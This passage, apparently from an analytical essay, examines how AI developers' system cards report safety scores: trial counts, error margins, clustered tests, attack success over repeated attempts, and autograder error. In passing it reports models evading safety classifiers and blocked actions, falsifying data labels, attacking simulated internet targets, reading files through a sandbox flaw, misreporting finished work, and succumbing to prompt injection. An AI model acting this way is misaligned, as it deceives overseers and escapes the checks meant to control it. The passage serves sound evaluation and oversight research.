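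Rounding can also help the reader work out a minimum number of trials. OpenAI reports a score of 99.99 percent for GPT-6 Astra on the instruction hierarchy. If that is a plain pass rate, the model failed at least once, and OpenAI must have run at least 6,667 trials, because one failure in fewer trials would have rounded to 99.98 or lower. A score of 100.00 would not have given a minimum, since a model can get that score on any number of trials.

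The same method works on one of the zeros in the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI tested how its models react when Auto-review, a second model that checks a coding agent's riskier commands, has just blocked one of their actions. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the block. The older GPT-5.6 Sol exploited gaps in the system in 0.3 percent of cases, which requires at least 286 cases. If OpenAI gave Astra at least as many, its zero rules out a failure rate above about 1 percent. Sol tried to get around the block in some way 5 percent of the time, so this weak bound is still enough to show an improvement.

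### Recovering the number of trials from Anthropic's margins

The main tables of harmful-request results in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 card have error margins but no prompt counts. For the method, the card refers readers to the Claude Opus 5 card (July 2026), which refers them to the Claude Sonnet 5 card. The corresponding tables in both of those cards also have margins but no counts.

A margin still contains the number of trials in disguise. Rearranging the standard formula gives

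n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m².

This assumes that the margins are simple 95 percent intervals. The ranges that extend past 100 percent suggest they are, since none of the three better methods could produce such a range.

The Claude Fable 5.1 card reports that the model responded appropriately in 60 percent (± 14) of multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm when tested through the bare interface. The formula gives 3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4/0.14², or about 47 conversations. Because Anthropic rounded both numbers, the count could be anywhere from 44 to 51.

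The test probably had 50 conversations. The seven scores on it for the Fable and Mythos models in the June and September 2026 cards are 54, 58, 60, 70, 94, 96 and 100. All are even, as they would be if each conversation were worth two percentage points. Anthropic also wrote in the Sonnet 4.5 card that each of its multi-turn tests had 50 to 100 conversations.

The 100 in that list belongs to the older Claude Fable 5, tested on claude.ai. With 47 to 50 conversations, a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6 percent. In the July card, the same model had scored 96 percent (± 6) on the test. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates of its evaluations, and a revised system prompt may also have helped. But chance alone could explain the change, since a model that fails in 4 percent of conversations will get through 50 without a failure about 13 percent of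 the time.

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94 percent (± 7) on claude.ai in the September table, but the drop from the earlier model's 100 percent could be due to chance. If the test had 50 conversations, the new model failed three and the earlier one failed none. When two equally safe models have three failures between them, all three will fall on the same model about a quarter of the time.

The single-turn child safety results are similarly hard to rank. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 both scored 100 percent through the bare interface, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 99.90 percent (± 0.15). That margin of error implies about 1,700 answers. If the two older models gave as many, their perfect scores are compatible with failure rates of up to 0.18 percent, higher than the 0.10 percent observed for Claude Fable 5.1.

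The overall single-turn results are more puzzling. These are the September card's harmless response rates through the bare interface, with the number of answers each margin implies.

| Model | Harmless response rate | Implied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73%) | 3,600 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16%) | 53,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15%) | 55,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21%) | 26,000 |
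| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% (± 0.20%) | 27,000 |

Part of the pattern comes from how Anthropic pools results. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic explained that it combines results with extended thinking on and off for models that offer both settings, such as Opus and Sonnet. For Fable and Mythos models, it reports results with thinking on only. Opus and Sonnet have twice as many answers as Fable and Mythos, as expected if every model gets the same prompts in each setting.

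Claude Fable 5.1 should then have about 26,000 answers and a margin of about 0.27 points. Its claude.ai score of 99.53 percent (± 0.08) does imply about 28,000 answers. Only the result for the bare interface doesn't match this estimate, and Anthropic doesn't explain why.

Other numbers in the card make it unlikely that Anthropic ran fewer prompts in that configuration. The margins of error for child safety and for suicide and self-harm imply about 1,700 and 2,300 answers, or about 4,000 together. That is already more than the 3,600 implied for the whole test, which covers 16 policy areas. Unless the overall rate leaves out some of these answers, 3,600 can't be the real number.

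Anthropic may also have calculated this margin differently, in a way that accounts for related answers. It tests prompts in seven languages, and 26,000 divided by seven is about 3,700. But the match may be a coincidence, and it would be odd to use a different method for one cell of a table. The margin may also be a misprint. Printing the number of trials would have settled the question. Whatever the reason, the comparison with Claude Opus 5 still holds, because the gap of 1.67 points is larger than the two margins combined.

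### When trials are not independent

Every calculation so far has treated the trials as independent, but in Anthropic's multi-turn tests they clearly aren't. For each test case, Anthropic's experts specify a persona, a goal and a set of tactics, and another Claude model plays the user. For the Claude Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic added a test on influence operations, such as creating networks of fake citizens to post on social media. It used each of the test's 16 scenarios to generate 10 conversations, 160 in total. If a scenario's approach works on a model in one conversation, it is more likely to work in the other nine.

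Statisticians describe this likeness with a within-scenario correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0, conversations from the same scenario are no more alike than any others. At ρ = 1, all ten always have the same outcome, so nine of them are redundant. For k conversations per scenario, the effective sample size is

n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, the 160 conversations carry as much information about the average failure rate as about 29 independent ones (160/5.5). Generating twenty conversations per scenario would raise the effective number only from 29 to about 30, while doubling the number of scenarios would raise it to 58.

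If a model passed all 160 conversations and they were independent, the zero-failure bound on its failure rate would be 1.9 percent. With a correlation of 0.5 between conversations in the same scenario, the effective sample size is 29 and the bound rises to about 10 percent. This is an approximation, because the bound also depends on how failures are spread across scenarios. Bowyer and colleagues use a model in which each scenario has its own failure rate, which gives a bound of about 6 percent at the same correlation. Both figures are several times higher than the bound for independent conversations.

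A correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. It matches the average setting in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, but Anthropic hasn't published a figure for its own tests. The correlation is certainly below 1, because results apparently varied between conversations in the same test case. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic describes a case involving a design file with signs that it was for a firearm. In a few conversations, the model helped with the file before recognising the problem, and in the others it apparently didn't.

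A perfect score also makes it impossible to estimate the correlation, because there are no failures to show clustering. At 100 percent, the usual margin of error is zero, and the standard correction for clustered data leaves it at zero. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered tests of limited size, neither margin contained the true rate as often as it should have. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian one that modelled the clusters did so at every size.

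The self-harm test may be the most extreme case. In 2025, Anthropic generated 10 conversations for each test case in its multi-turn tests. If it still does, the 50 conversations come from five test cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between conversations from the same test case, Claude Fable 5's perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate of 20 to 30 percent across new test cases of the same kind.

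These larger numbers apply when a score is taken to cover a whole subject, which is how readers usually take a score on "suicide and self-harm". The number of scenarios then matters more than the number of conversations. A developer could reasonably object that it cares only about the scenarios in the test, perhaps because its experts chose them to cover the most important risks. In that case, all the conversations count toward estimating how often the model fails on those scenarios. A card should therefore give both the number of scenarios and the number of conversations.

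### What printed counts make possible

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card includes results from two outside testers, with counts. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, gave the models a simulated research task on AI welfare and counted the runs in which they falsified data labels. In control runs, the prompts explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. The UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking challenges and counted the runs in which it attacked targets on a simulated internet. One version of the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and the other ruled it out more explicitly.

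With the counts, anyone can calculate a Wilson interval.

| Test | Runs with the bad behaviour | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| False labels, GPT-6 Astra | 17 of 10,000 | 0.11 to 0.27% |
| False labels, GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 of 100 | 27 to 46% |
| False labels, GPT-6 Astra, control runs | 0 of 20,000 | 0 to 0.02% |
| Internet attacks, rules silent on access | 60 of 499 | 9.5 to 15.2% |
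| Internet attacks, access ruled out more explicitly | 2 of 500 | 0.1 to 1.4% |

Apollo ran GPT-5.6 Sol only 100 times, so the interval for its falsification rate is almost 20 percentage points wide. But even with the lowest plausible rate for Sol and the highest for Astra, Sol falsified labels about 100 times as often as Astra.

At Astra's rate of 17 in 10,000, a test of 100 runs would have found no false labels about 84 percent of the time. If Apollo had tested both models only 100 times, OpenAI's card would most likely have shown 0 percent for Astra, and readers would not have known that the model sometimes falsifies data.

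The clean result in the control runs is also much more informative because Apollo did 20,000 of them. If the explanation about welfare had made no difference, Apollo should have seen about 34 false labels, but it saw none. With only 1,000 control runs, it would have expected one or two, and would have seen none by chance almost one time in five.

OpenAI also reports the sample size for one of its own zero results. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models and used an automated monitor to grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Neither model received a 4, the grade for misbehaviour that is part of a broader plan. If the tasks were independent, this rules out a rate of 4s above about one in 18,000.

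Reporting the number of trials doesn't solve the problem of clustering. All 10,000 of Apollo's baseline runs repeat the same simulated research task, so the narrow interval for Astra applies only to that task, not to data labelling in general. Astra also often remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested, which gives Apollo a separate reason to doubt that the low rate is good evidence of the model's alignment.

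## What does an overall score leave out?

According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.30 percent of single messages that posed a risk of suicide or self-harm, but behaved appropriately in only 60 percent of multi-turn conversations with a simulated user about the same subject. Both scores can be correct because a pass rate is an average over a set of trials, and the developer decides which trials to include and what counts as one trial. Those choices can change a score much more than switching from one model to the next.

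### The system prompt and the length of the conversation

The system prompt of claude.ai raised Fable 5.1's overall harmless response rate from 94.67 to 99.53 percent, so its failure rate fell by a factor of eleven, from 5.33 to 0.47 percent. The prompt also changed how the model ranked among the four Claude models that Anthropic tested in both configurations. Fable 5.1 did worst through the bare interface, but on claude.ai it came second, 0.01 points behind Claude Fable 5, and Claude Opus 5 came last with 98.54 percent. Fable 5.1 therefore looks safer than Opus 5 on claude.ai but less safe through the bare interface.

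In some subjects the length of the exchange matters even more. These are Fable 5.1's pass rates, in percent, for the three subjects where the card tabulates scores for both single messages and whole conversations.

| Subject | Single message, bare interface | Conversation, bare interface | Single message, claude.ai | Conversation, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30 | 60 | 100 | 94 |
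| Child safety | 99.90 | 84 | 99.98 | 100 |
| Election integrity | 99.67 | 90 | 100 | 88 |

Conversation length explains only a little of the drop, even though a conversation fails if the model slips at any point and a longer one offers more chances to fail. If each reply independently had a 99.30 percent chance of being harmless, a conversation would need about 73 replies before its chance of passing fell to 60 percent, and the test conversations are probably much shorter. Most of the difference must come from harder material and different marking. The simulated user has a goal and a set of tactics, and Anthropic marks each conversation against a rubric written for that subject.

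Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes loosened a limit it had already set. In conversations about self-harm, it tended to acknowledge that hurting oneself can bring relief, though always in replies that discouraged it. Some of the failures behind the 60 percent are probably of this milder type. The system prompt fixed most of the problems in the first two subjects but had no visible effect on election integrity.

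OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy in its simulated mental health conversations, while Anthropic reports the share of conversations without a lapse. If a model had 50 conversations of ten replies and gave one bad reply in each of 20 conversations, it would score 60 percent by Anthropic's measure, because 30 of the 50 conversations had no lapse. It would score 96 percent by OpenAI's, because 480 of the 500 replies were fine. Anthropic's measure is more useful to someone worried about a vulnerable user who talks to the model for an hour, and OpenAI's is more useful to someone estimating how much bad advice the model produces in total.

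Each of these numbers measures Fable 5.1's safety in only one setting. The bare interface is roughly what a software company gets before it adds its own instructions. The claude.ai result is closer to what an ordinary subscriber gets, but Anthropic ran both tests without the real-time classifiers and monitoring that surround the released product. Neither result covers the model's work as an agent, where refusal rates were lower. It refused 90.3 percent of malicious requests in Anthropic's coding tool and 85.71 percent (96 of 112) of malicious tasks on a simulated computer. The LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* summarizes the results for ordinary harmful requests as "a little worse on single turn actions, but is basically fine". That summary is fair for users of claude.ai but rather generous for a company that puts the bare model into a counselling app.

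An overall score sometimes includes answers from a model other than the one named in the table. When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model can answer instead. In a test of prompt injection in coding tasks, attackers succeeded in 9.26 percent of their attempts on Fable 5.1, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 had answered 95 percent of the requests. Anthropic reports that every successful attack was on an answer from Opus 4.8, and that none succeeded on the 369 requests Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26 percent figure is useful to a customer, who gets whichever model responds, but it is very weak evidence about Fable 5.1. The result on the 369 requests may also make Fable 5.1 look safer than it is, because the classifier had already removed the requests it rated most suspicious.

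Outside testers had the same difficulty with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of capability scores. One included the substitute model's answers, and the other counted every refusal as a failure.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that developers should test what a model can do before adding any safety measures, test whether the measures work, and publish both results. A model may look safe only because it isn't capable enough to do harm, in which case nobody knows whether its safeguards would hold in a stronger successor. If a developer publishes only the results with safeguards, readers can't judge how bad it would be if someone got past them by jailbreaking, further training or stealing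 the model.

To show the difference, Bowen and colleagues tested four models that were already ageing. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough that the models would answer them. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied less than 15 percent of the time, so they look alike on that score alone. But o1 answered 70 to 75 percent of the chemistry questions correctly and Gemini about 45 percent, which means that a successful jailbreak of o1 would give an attacker much more. GPT-4o was the worrying case because it did about as well as o1 on the chemistry questions and complied with 50 percent of the dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues describe the exercise as a proof of concept, and their cut-offs for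 "high" knowledge and compliance are arbitrary. Their argument does not depend on the exercise, or on their survey of what companies publish, which is out of date.

By this standard, both harmless response rates for Fable 5.1 fall somewhere in the middle, because the model had its safety training in each case but not its outer filters. Anthropic comes closer to a proper pair in its test of influence campaigns, where a model has to run a voter-suppression operation on simulated social media. A variant with reduced safety training had a median score of 29.5 out of 32, while the fully trained model refused to take part. A table of refusals would have shown a perfect score, without showing that the model was refusing a task it was almost fully able to do.

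### One attempt, fifteen attempts, a thousand

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent. The model withstands one attempt with probability 1 − p and k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79 percent of the malicious instructions that an automated attacker hid in material the model read. The failure rate, p, is therefore 0.21 percent.

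| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% |
| 15 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 19% |
| 330 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 88% |

OpenAI also reports an outside tester's results for repeated attempts. Gray Swan took 1,810 attacks from its public competitions, in which people try to hijack AI agents, and estimated how often at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts. The estimate was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Applying the formula to OpenAI's internal rates gives 3 percent for Astra and 44 percent for Sol. The first figure is lower than Gray Swan's estimate and the second is higher, so no simple conversion between the two tests would fit both models.

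The tests differ in several ways, and one difference probably favours Astra on OpenAI's internal test. OpenAI had trained Astra on attacks from GPT-Red, the attacker in that test, while Gray Swan's attacks came from people. On the internal test, the formula implies that Astra is about fourteen times harder than Sol to break within 15 attempts. On Gray Swan's test, it is about three times harder. That is still a large improvement, and the threefold figure seems more likely to apply to an attacker from outside OpenAI.

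Real attempts also aren't independent, as Anthropic's detailed results show. In the coding test described above, an automated attacker from Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 9.26 percent chance of success, a scenario would survive all 200 about four times in a billion, but nine of the 40 did. The attacks evidently worked often in some scenarios and never in others, which the average doesn't show.

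A developer can describe the same test with two very different numbers. In a test on simulated computers, two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, or 0.07 percent. Those successes came in different scenarios, so the attacker succeeded at least once in two of the 14 scenarios, or 14 percent. The lower figure better describes the risk from an attacker who gets one attempt, while the higher figure better describes the risk from one who can keep trying until something works.

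Dependence between attempts can also make attacks succeed more often than the formula predicts, because attackers learn from their failures and p rises as they improve. When Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its coding attacker, the success rate on the same 40 scenarios rose from 9.26 to 56.87 percent, and only two scenarios had no successful attacks. Anthropic considers this attacker's advantage unrealistic because Gray Swan had trained it on the test scenarios.

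Anthropic gives an example of another kind of dependence, in which someone sends one malicious email to a thousand inboxes and an AI agent summarises each inbox. At Astra's rate, about two of the thousand agents would obey the email on average. If the outcomes were independent, the attacker would get at least one victim about 88 percent of the time. But the agents are copies of one model reading the same text, so they will tend to react alike. In the extreme case, 998 out of a thousand such emails would catch nobody and the other two would catch everybody, so the average would be the same but the worst attack would be far more damaging.

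Even the rate for a single attempt depends on how the tester weights the results. On a version of Gray Swan's competition benchmark, the card reports a 0.6 percent attack success rate for Claude Fable 5 with one attempt. When Anthropic splits the runs by which model answered, the rates are 1.13 percent for the substitute and 1.43 percent for Fable 5 itself. If each run counted equally, the overall rate would fall between these two. Perhaps Anthropic gave each scenario the same weight regardless of how many runs it had, but the company doesn't explain the difference.

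### Twenty bad sessions out of 4,100

For its automated behavioural audit, Anthropic wrote about 2,100 scenarios, most of them by hand. They include attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave unprompted, and routine work. An investigator model acts out each scenario with the model under test. The investigator can play the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. Two investigators cover many of the scenarios, which gives about 4,100 sessions per tested model. A judge model reads each session and scores it out of 10 on several dozen dimensions, such as deception of the user, sycophancy and help with biological weapons.

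The judge scores nearly every session on every dimension, leaving a score out only if the dimension could not possibly apply. A conversation about someone's personal finances, for example, also gets a score for harmful sexual content. Anthropic then averages each dimension over all the sessions, so for a rare and serious behaviour, most of the scores in the average come from sessions where it was never likely to appear.

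Suppose that a model behaves as badly as possible on some dimension in 20 sessions, scoring 10 in each, and scores 1 in the other 4,080. Its average is

(20 × 10 + 4,080 × 1)/4,100 = 1.044.

A model that never showed the behaviour would average 1, so the 20 terrible sessions raised the score by about 0.04 on a ten-point scale. If scores in ordinary sessions vary by about a point, that is roughly the margin of error for comparing two models. The score would rise by the same amount if 180 sessions went from 1 to 2, which might mean no more than a slightly evasive tone. If only 200 of the scenarios gave the model a real opportunity to misbehave, it misbehaved in one in ten of them, a rate that readers can't work out from the 1.044 average alone.

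Anthropic warns that the absolute scores partly reflect the choice of scenarios and are often hard to interpret, and calls them "valuable primarily for comparing models". Comparing models within a card is sensible because they all face the same list of scenarios, but this doesn't hold for scores from different cards. The audit for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of that card. In a set of that size, the same 20 sessions would have moved the average by 0.08. If the scenarios added since then are unrelated to the behaviour, its effect on the average would have halved without any change in the model.

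Even within one card, the ranking depends on the mix of test scenarios. In July 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on the audit. In September, Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, came out slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. It was more willing to cooperate with misuse and to believe unverifiable claims of authorisation, but less likely to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. A set of scenarios with more long office tasks and fewer attempts at misuse might well have reversed the order, and would be more realistic for some customers.

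One remedy is to report how many sessions were bad instead of how bad the average session was. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this in its November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, for scores based on the model's internal workings. The card gives the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher. In the example above, the model with 20 terrible sessions would get 0.5 percent and the one with 180 slightly worse sessions would get zero. The share still depends on the mix of scenarios, but harmless sessions don't dilute the severity of the bad ones.

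Some behaviour is too rare for either measure to capture. In one of thousands of trials during outside testing, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in a partner's sandbox to read files it should not have had access to. Anthropic learned of the incident from the partner, not from the audit, and judged it minor. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well.

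### From a rate to a number of failures

The number of failures to expect in use is the failure rate multiplied by the number of relevant requests. Cards usually report the failure rate but seldom the number of requests. At Fable 5.1's failure rates, a million harmful requests like those in the test would produce about 4,700 harmful answers on claude.ai and about 53,000 through the bare interface. A reader can't tell from the harmless response rate whether a million such requests arrive in a day or a decade.

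An overall safety score leaves out how many harmful requests a service receives, which can affect the number of harmful answers more than the score does. Take a service that handles 100 million messages a day and fails on 0.47 percent of harmful requests. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, it gives 47 harmful answers a day. If one in 100 is, it gives 4,700. No plausible improvement in the safety score would make that much difference. Harmful answers can also increase while the score improves, since a model that halves its failure rate while its use triples will produce 50 percent more of them.

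Multiplying a test's failure rate by all of a product's traffic would overstate the number of failures, because developers fill their tests with difficult and harmful prompts. OpenAI's estimate of 466 harassment violations per million outputs, mentioned earlier, avoids this problem because it came from ordinary conversations. Multiplying that rate by the total number of outputs, which OpenAI will know, would give an estimate of the total number of violations.

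Rates from real use also depend on what counts as a trial. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models and found Fable 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. In July, it reported the same upper limit for Claude Opus 5. A completion is normally a single output, and an agent may produce hundreds in one job. If a job takes 100 completions and each incident falls in a different job, a rate of 0.01 percent of completions means incidents in 1 percent of jobs. Most completions are also routine steps with no restriction to get around, so the rate would be higher, perhaps much higher, if Anthropic counted only cases where a safeguard was in the model's way.

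### Why developers still publish overall scores

The alternative to an overall score is a very large table. Anthropic tests single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, or 112 combinations for each model configuration. Few people would read them all, and much of what they read would be noise. If two equally safe models were compared on all 112 at the usual 5 percent level, five or six comparisons would show a significant difference by chance. A developer looking for good news could quote one of those. An overall score prevents this if the developer decides how to calculate it before seeing the results.

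Overall scores also vary less by chance than scores for single topics. The margin of error on Fable 5.1's claude.ai score is 0.08 points overall and 7 points for self-harm conversations, so a general decline in safety will be detectable in the overall score long before it is in the self-harm score.

An overall score can also help a developer find a problem. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67 percent, almost two points below Opus 5, and Anthropic traced most of the gap to requests about illegal substances. If the 16 areas count equally, Fable 5.1's score for illegal substances was at least 13 points lower than Opus 5's. Anthropic describes the answers that lowered the score but doesn't publish the score itself. It publishes separate scores only for child safety, self-harm and disordered eating, which are all above the average.

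OpenAI reports both an overall harm rate and a breakdown by type of harm for a test of GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work. Astra caused unintended harm in 3.4 percent of cases. When OpenAI added its standard policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate fell to 3.0 percent. Most of the improvement was in unauthorised transactions, which fell from 6.8 to 4.3 percent. Data leaks went from 4.3 to 4.5 percent, which may be noise. A company worried mainly about leaks can see from the breakdown that the policy is unlikely to help it much, even though the overall rate fell.

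## How much of the last one percent is grader error?

When a system card reports a score of 99 percent, the autograder marked the other 1 percent of answers as failures. Some of those answers may have been fine, and some of the answers it passed may have been harmful. A few grading errors make little difference on a test where models score 70 percent, but where they score 99 percent, errors can account for the whole gap between two models, or between one model and a perfect score.

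Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the autograder catches, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly fails. The observed failure rate is then

ps + (1 − p)f.

Very different models can get the same score.

| True failure rate (p) | Real failures caught (s) | Good answers wrongly failed (f) | Printed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 1% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 0.6% | 99% |
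| 2% | 50% | 0% | 99% |
| 5% | 20% | 0% | 99% |

The model in the first row never fails, while the one in the last row fails on one request in twenty.

Wrongly failed answers matter most when a model's score is near perfect, because there are few real failures and many good answers to misjudge. Suppose an autograder catches 90 percent of real failures and wrongly fails 1 percent of good answers. About one in forty of the failures it records would be mistakes if the model's true failure rate were 30 percent, but more than two-thirds would be mistakes if the true rate were 0.5 percent.

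An autograder that misses half of all failures halves the measured failure rate, whatever the true rate is, but the error is harder to notice when failures are rare. If 1 percent of answers are harmful, an autograder that passes everything will agree with human markers 99 percent of the time. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports a similar problem in jailbreak tests. All the small graders of one standard design, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, underreported how often models complied with harmful requests. On one set of answers, the measured compliance rate was 0.0 percent, although larger graders and people found substantial compliance. The small graders still passed the usual checks of consistency and overall agreement. Developers presumably use larger graders, but a high agreement rate on a test where most answers are refusals would be weak evidence of their accuracy too.

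### Correcting the score

If s and f are known, the formula can be turned round to give the true failure rate:

p = (observed − f)/(s − f).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for autograders. If the observed failure rate is 1 percent, s is 80 percent and f is 0.5 percent, the corrected rate is 0.63 percent.

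The correction becomes unstable when s is close to f, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. An autograder like that fails good and bad answers about equally often, so its marks contain almost no information. When scores are near 100 percent, the correction is unstable even with a good autograder, because the numerator is a small difference between two small numbers. If f in the example is 0.9 percent instead of 0.5, the corrected rate falls from 0.63 to 0.13 percent. If f is 1.2 percent, the corrected rate is negative, which is impossible.

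A perfect score needs a correction too. The earlier zero-failure bound, roughly 3/n, applies to the rate at which the autograder flags answers. The bound on real failures is roughly 3/(ns), where s is the share of real failures the autograder catches. With 1,000 trials, no flags and an autograder that catches one failure in five, the bound rises from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. If s is unknown, the real failure rate can't be bounded this way. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined an autograder with roughly that catch rate on AI agents that handle transactions, likewise concludes that a reader given a 0 percent failure rate without human marks can't bound the real rate.

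### Estimating the error rates from human marks

To estimate s and f, people mark a sample of the answers that the autograder graded. The share of real failures that the autograder also failed gives s, and the share of good answers that it failed gives f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for GPT-5.4, which judged whether two comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others, which gives an s of 87 percent and an f of 3.2 percent.

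This was good enough for comparing reviewers but would be useless for a safety test with a score of 99 percent. An f of 3.2 percent is larger than the whole observed failure rate, and because it is based on only 94 pairs, its 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 9 percent. The sample also had 70 positive cases, while a random sample of 164 answers from a model that fails 1 percent of the time would contain one or two.

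When real failures are rare, it is very hard to estimate s, the share of them that the autograder catches. Suppose people mark 300 answers and find three real failures, two of which the autograder caught. The estimate of s is 67 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from 21 to 94 percent, so the corrected failure rate could vary more than fourfold.

A developer could add failures from a weaker or jailbroken model to the sample. The correction then assumes that the autograder spots both models' failures equally well, which is doubtful if the added failures are blatant and the new model's are subtle. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models identified explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

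Reviewing the flagged answers and the passes separately is more efficient. Suppose an autograder fails 100 of 10,000 answers. People read all 100 and confirm 60 as real failures. They also read 300 of the 9,900 passes, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. By the zero-failure bound, up to 1 percent of the passes, or 99 answers, could still be failures. The true failure rate is therefore between 0.6 and about 1.6 percent, and most of that uncertainty comes from answers the autograder passed. If a developer reviews only the flagged answers, its corrections can raise its score but not lower it.

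*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a software package that makes such corrections using prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the method takes the autograder's average over all the answers and adds the average difference between human and autograder marks on a random sample. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human marks for each model or condition, and the package does not report results with fewer than 15. He also argues that the correction is needed however well the autograder agrees with people. In one of his simulations, agreement was almost perfect by the usual standard (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81), yet uncorrected marks produced a false finding about 37 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

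Thirty human-graded answers are too few to check a near-perfect safety score. At a failure rate of 1 percent, a random sample of 30 answers contains no real failures about three times in four. If the autograder then agrees with the human graders on all 30, the method treats it as flawless. Arawjo notes that 100 percent agreement on a sample of that size "raises more questions than it answers". As a stopgap, he suggests adding two invented items to the sample, one that the autograder wrongly passed and one that it wrongly failed. In the simplest form of the method, this leaves the score unchanged but gives it a margin of about nine percentage points either way, which is too wide to show much about the last 1 percent of a 99 percent score.

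### Grader errors in published comparisons

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI's tests included a version of StrongReject with 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large selection of the errors, OpenAI (2025) concluded in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* that most of this gap came from mistakes by the autograder.

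The autograder tended to make mistakes when a model declined indirectly. In one prompt, a landlord who despised certain groups of tenants asked for a professional way to discourage them. Sonnet 4 passed by refusing bluntly, while Opus 4 failed for listing lawful screening criteria to apply equally to every applicant. Such mistakes affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models. In the formula, f was higher for Claude, so two equally safe models would have received different scores. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did so much worse that grader error couldn't explain their results.

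OpenAI probably made the problem worse by reporting how well each model withstood the most harmful 10 percent of jailbreak attempts. If that means the two worst-marked answers out of 20 for each question, the metric disproportionately counts answers that the autograder wrongly failed. A model that never failed, marked by an autograder that wrongly failed 1 percent of answers at random, would then score about 90 percent instead of 99.

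Developers also choose which kind of mistake to risk. Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading of harmful requests, described earlier, fails some answers that discourage drug use, which raises f in order to raise s. Many people would therefore accept some of the 5.33 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's answers that failed through the bare interface. Anthropic makes the opposite choice elsewhere in the same card. To measure how often the model lied about its own work during training, it used a classifier that flags only clear-cut cases, which gave a rate of 0.18 percent on the tasks used to compare models. The true rate is probably higher. A similar classifier for the misuse of login credentials never flagged the model on a fixed set of older training tasks, but the true rate there may also be above zero.

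Grader errors can also distort a comparison between two models when the error rate is the same for both. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 staff coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour (grade 3 or higher) in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a drop of 53 percent. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of good runs, about 27 of the flags for each model would be mistakes. That would leave 7 real cases for Astra and 46 for Sol, a drop of 85 percent. OpenAI reports that, apart from synthetic tests, every grade 4 the monitor has ever given was a false alarm.

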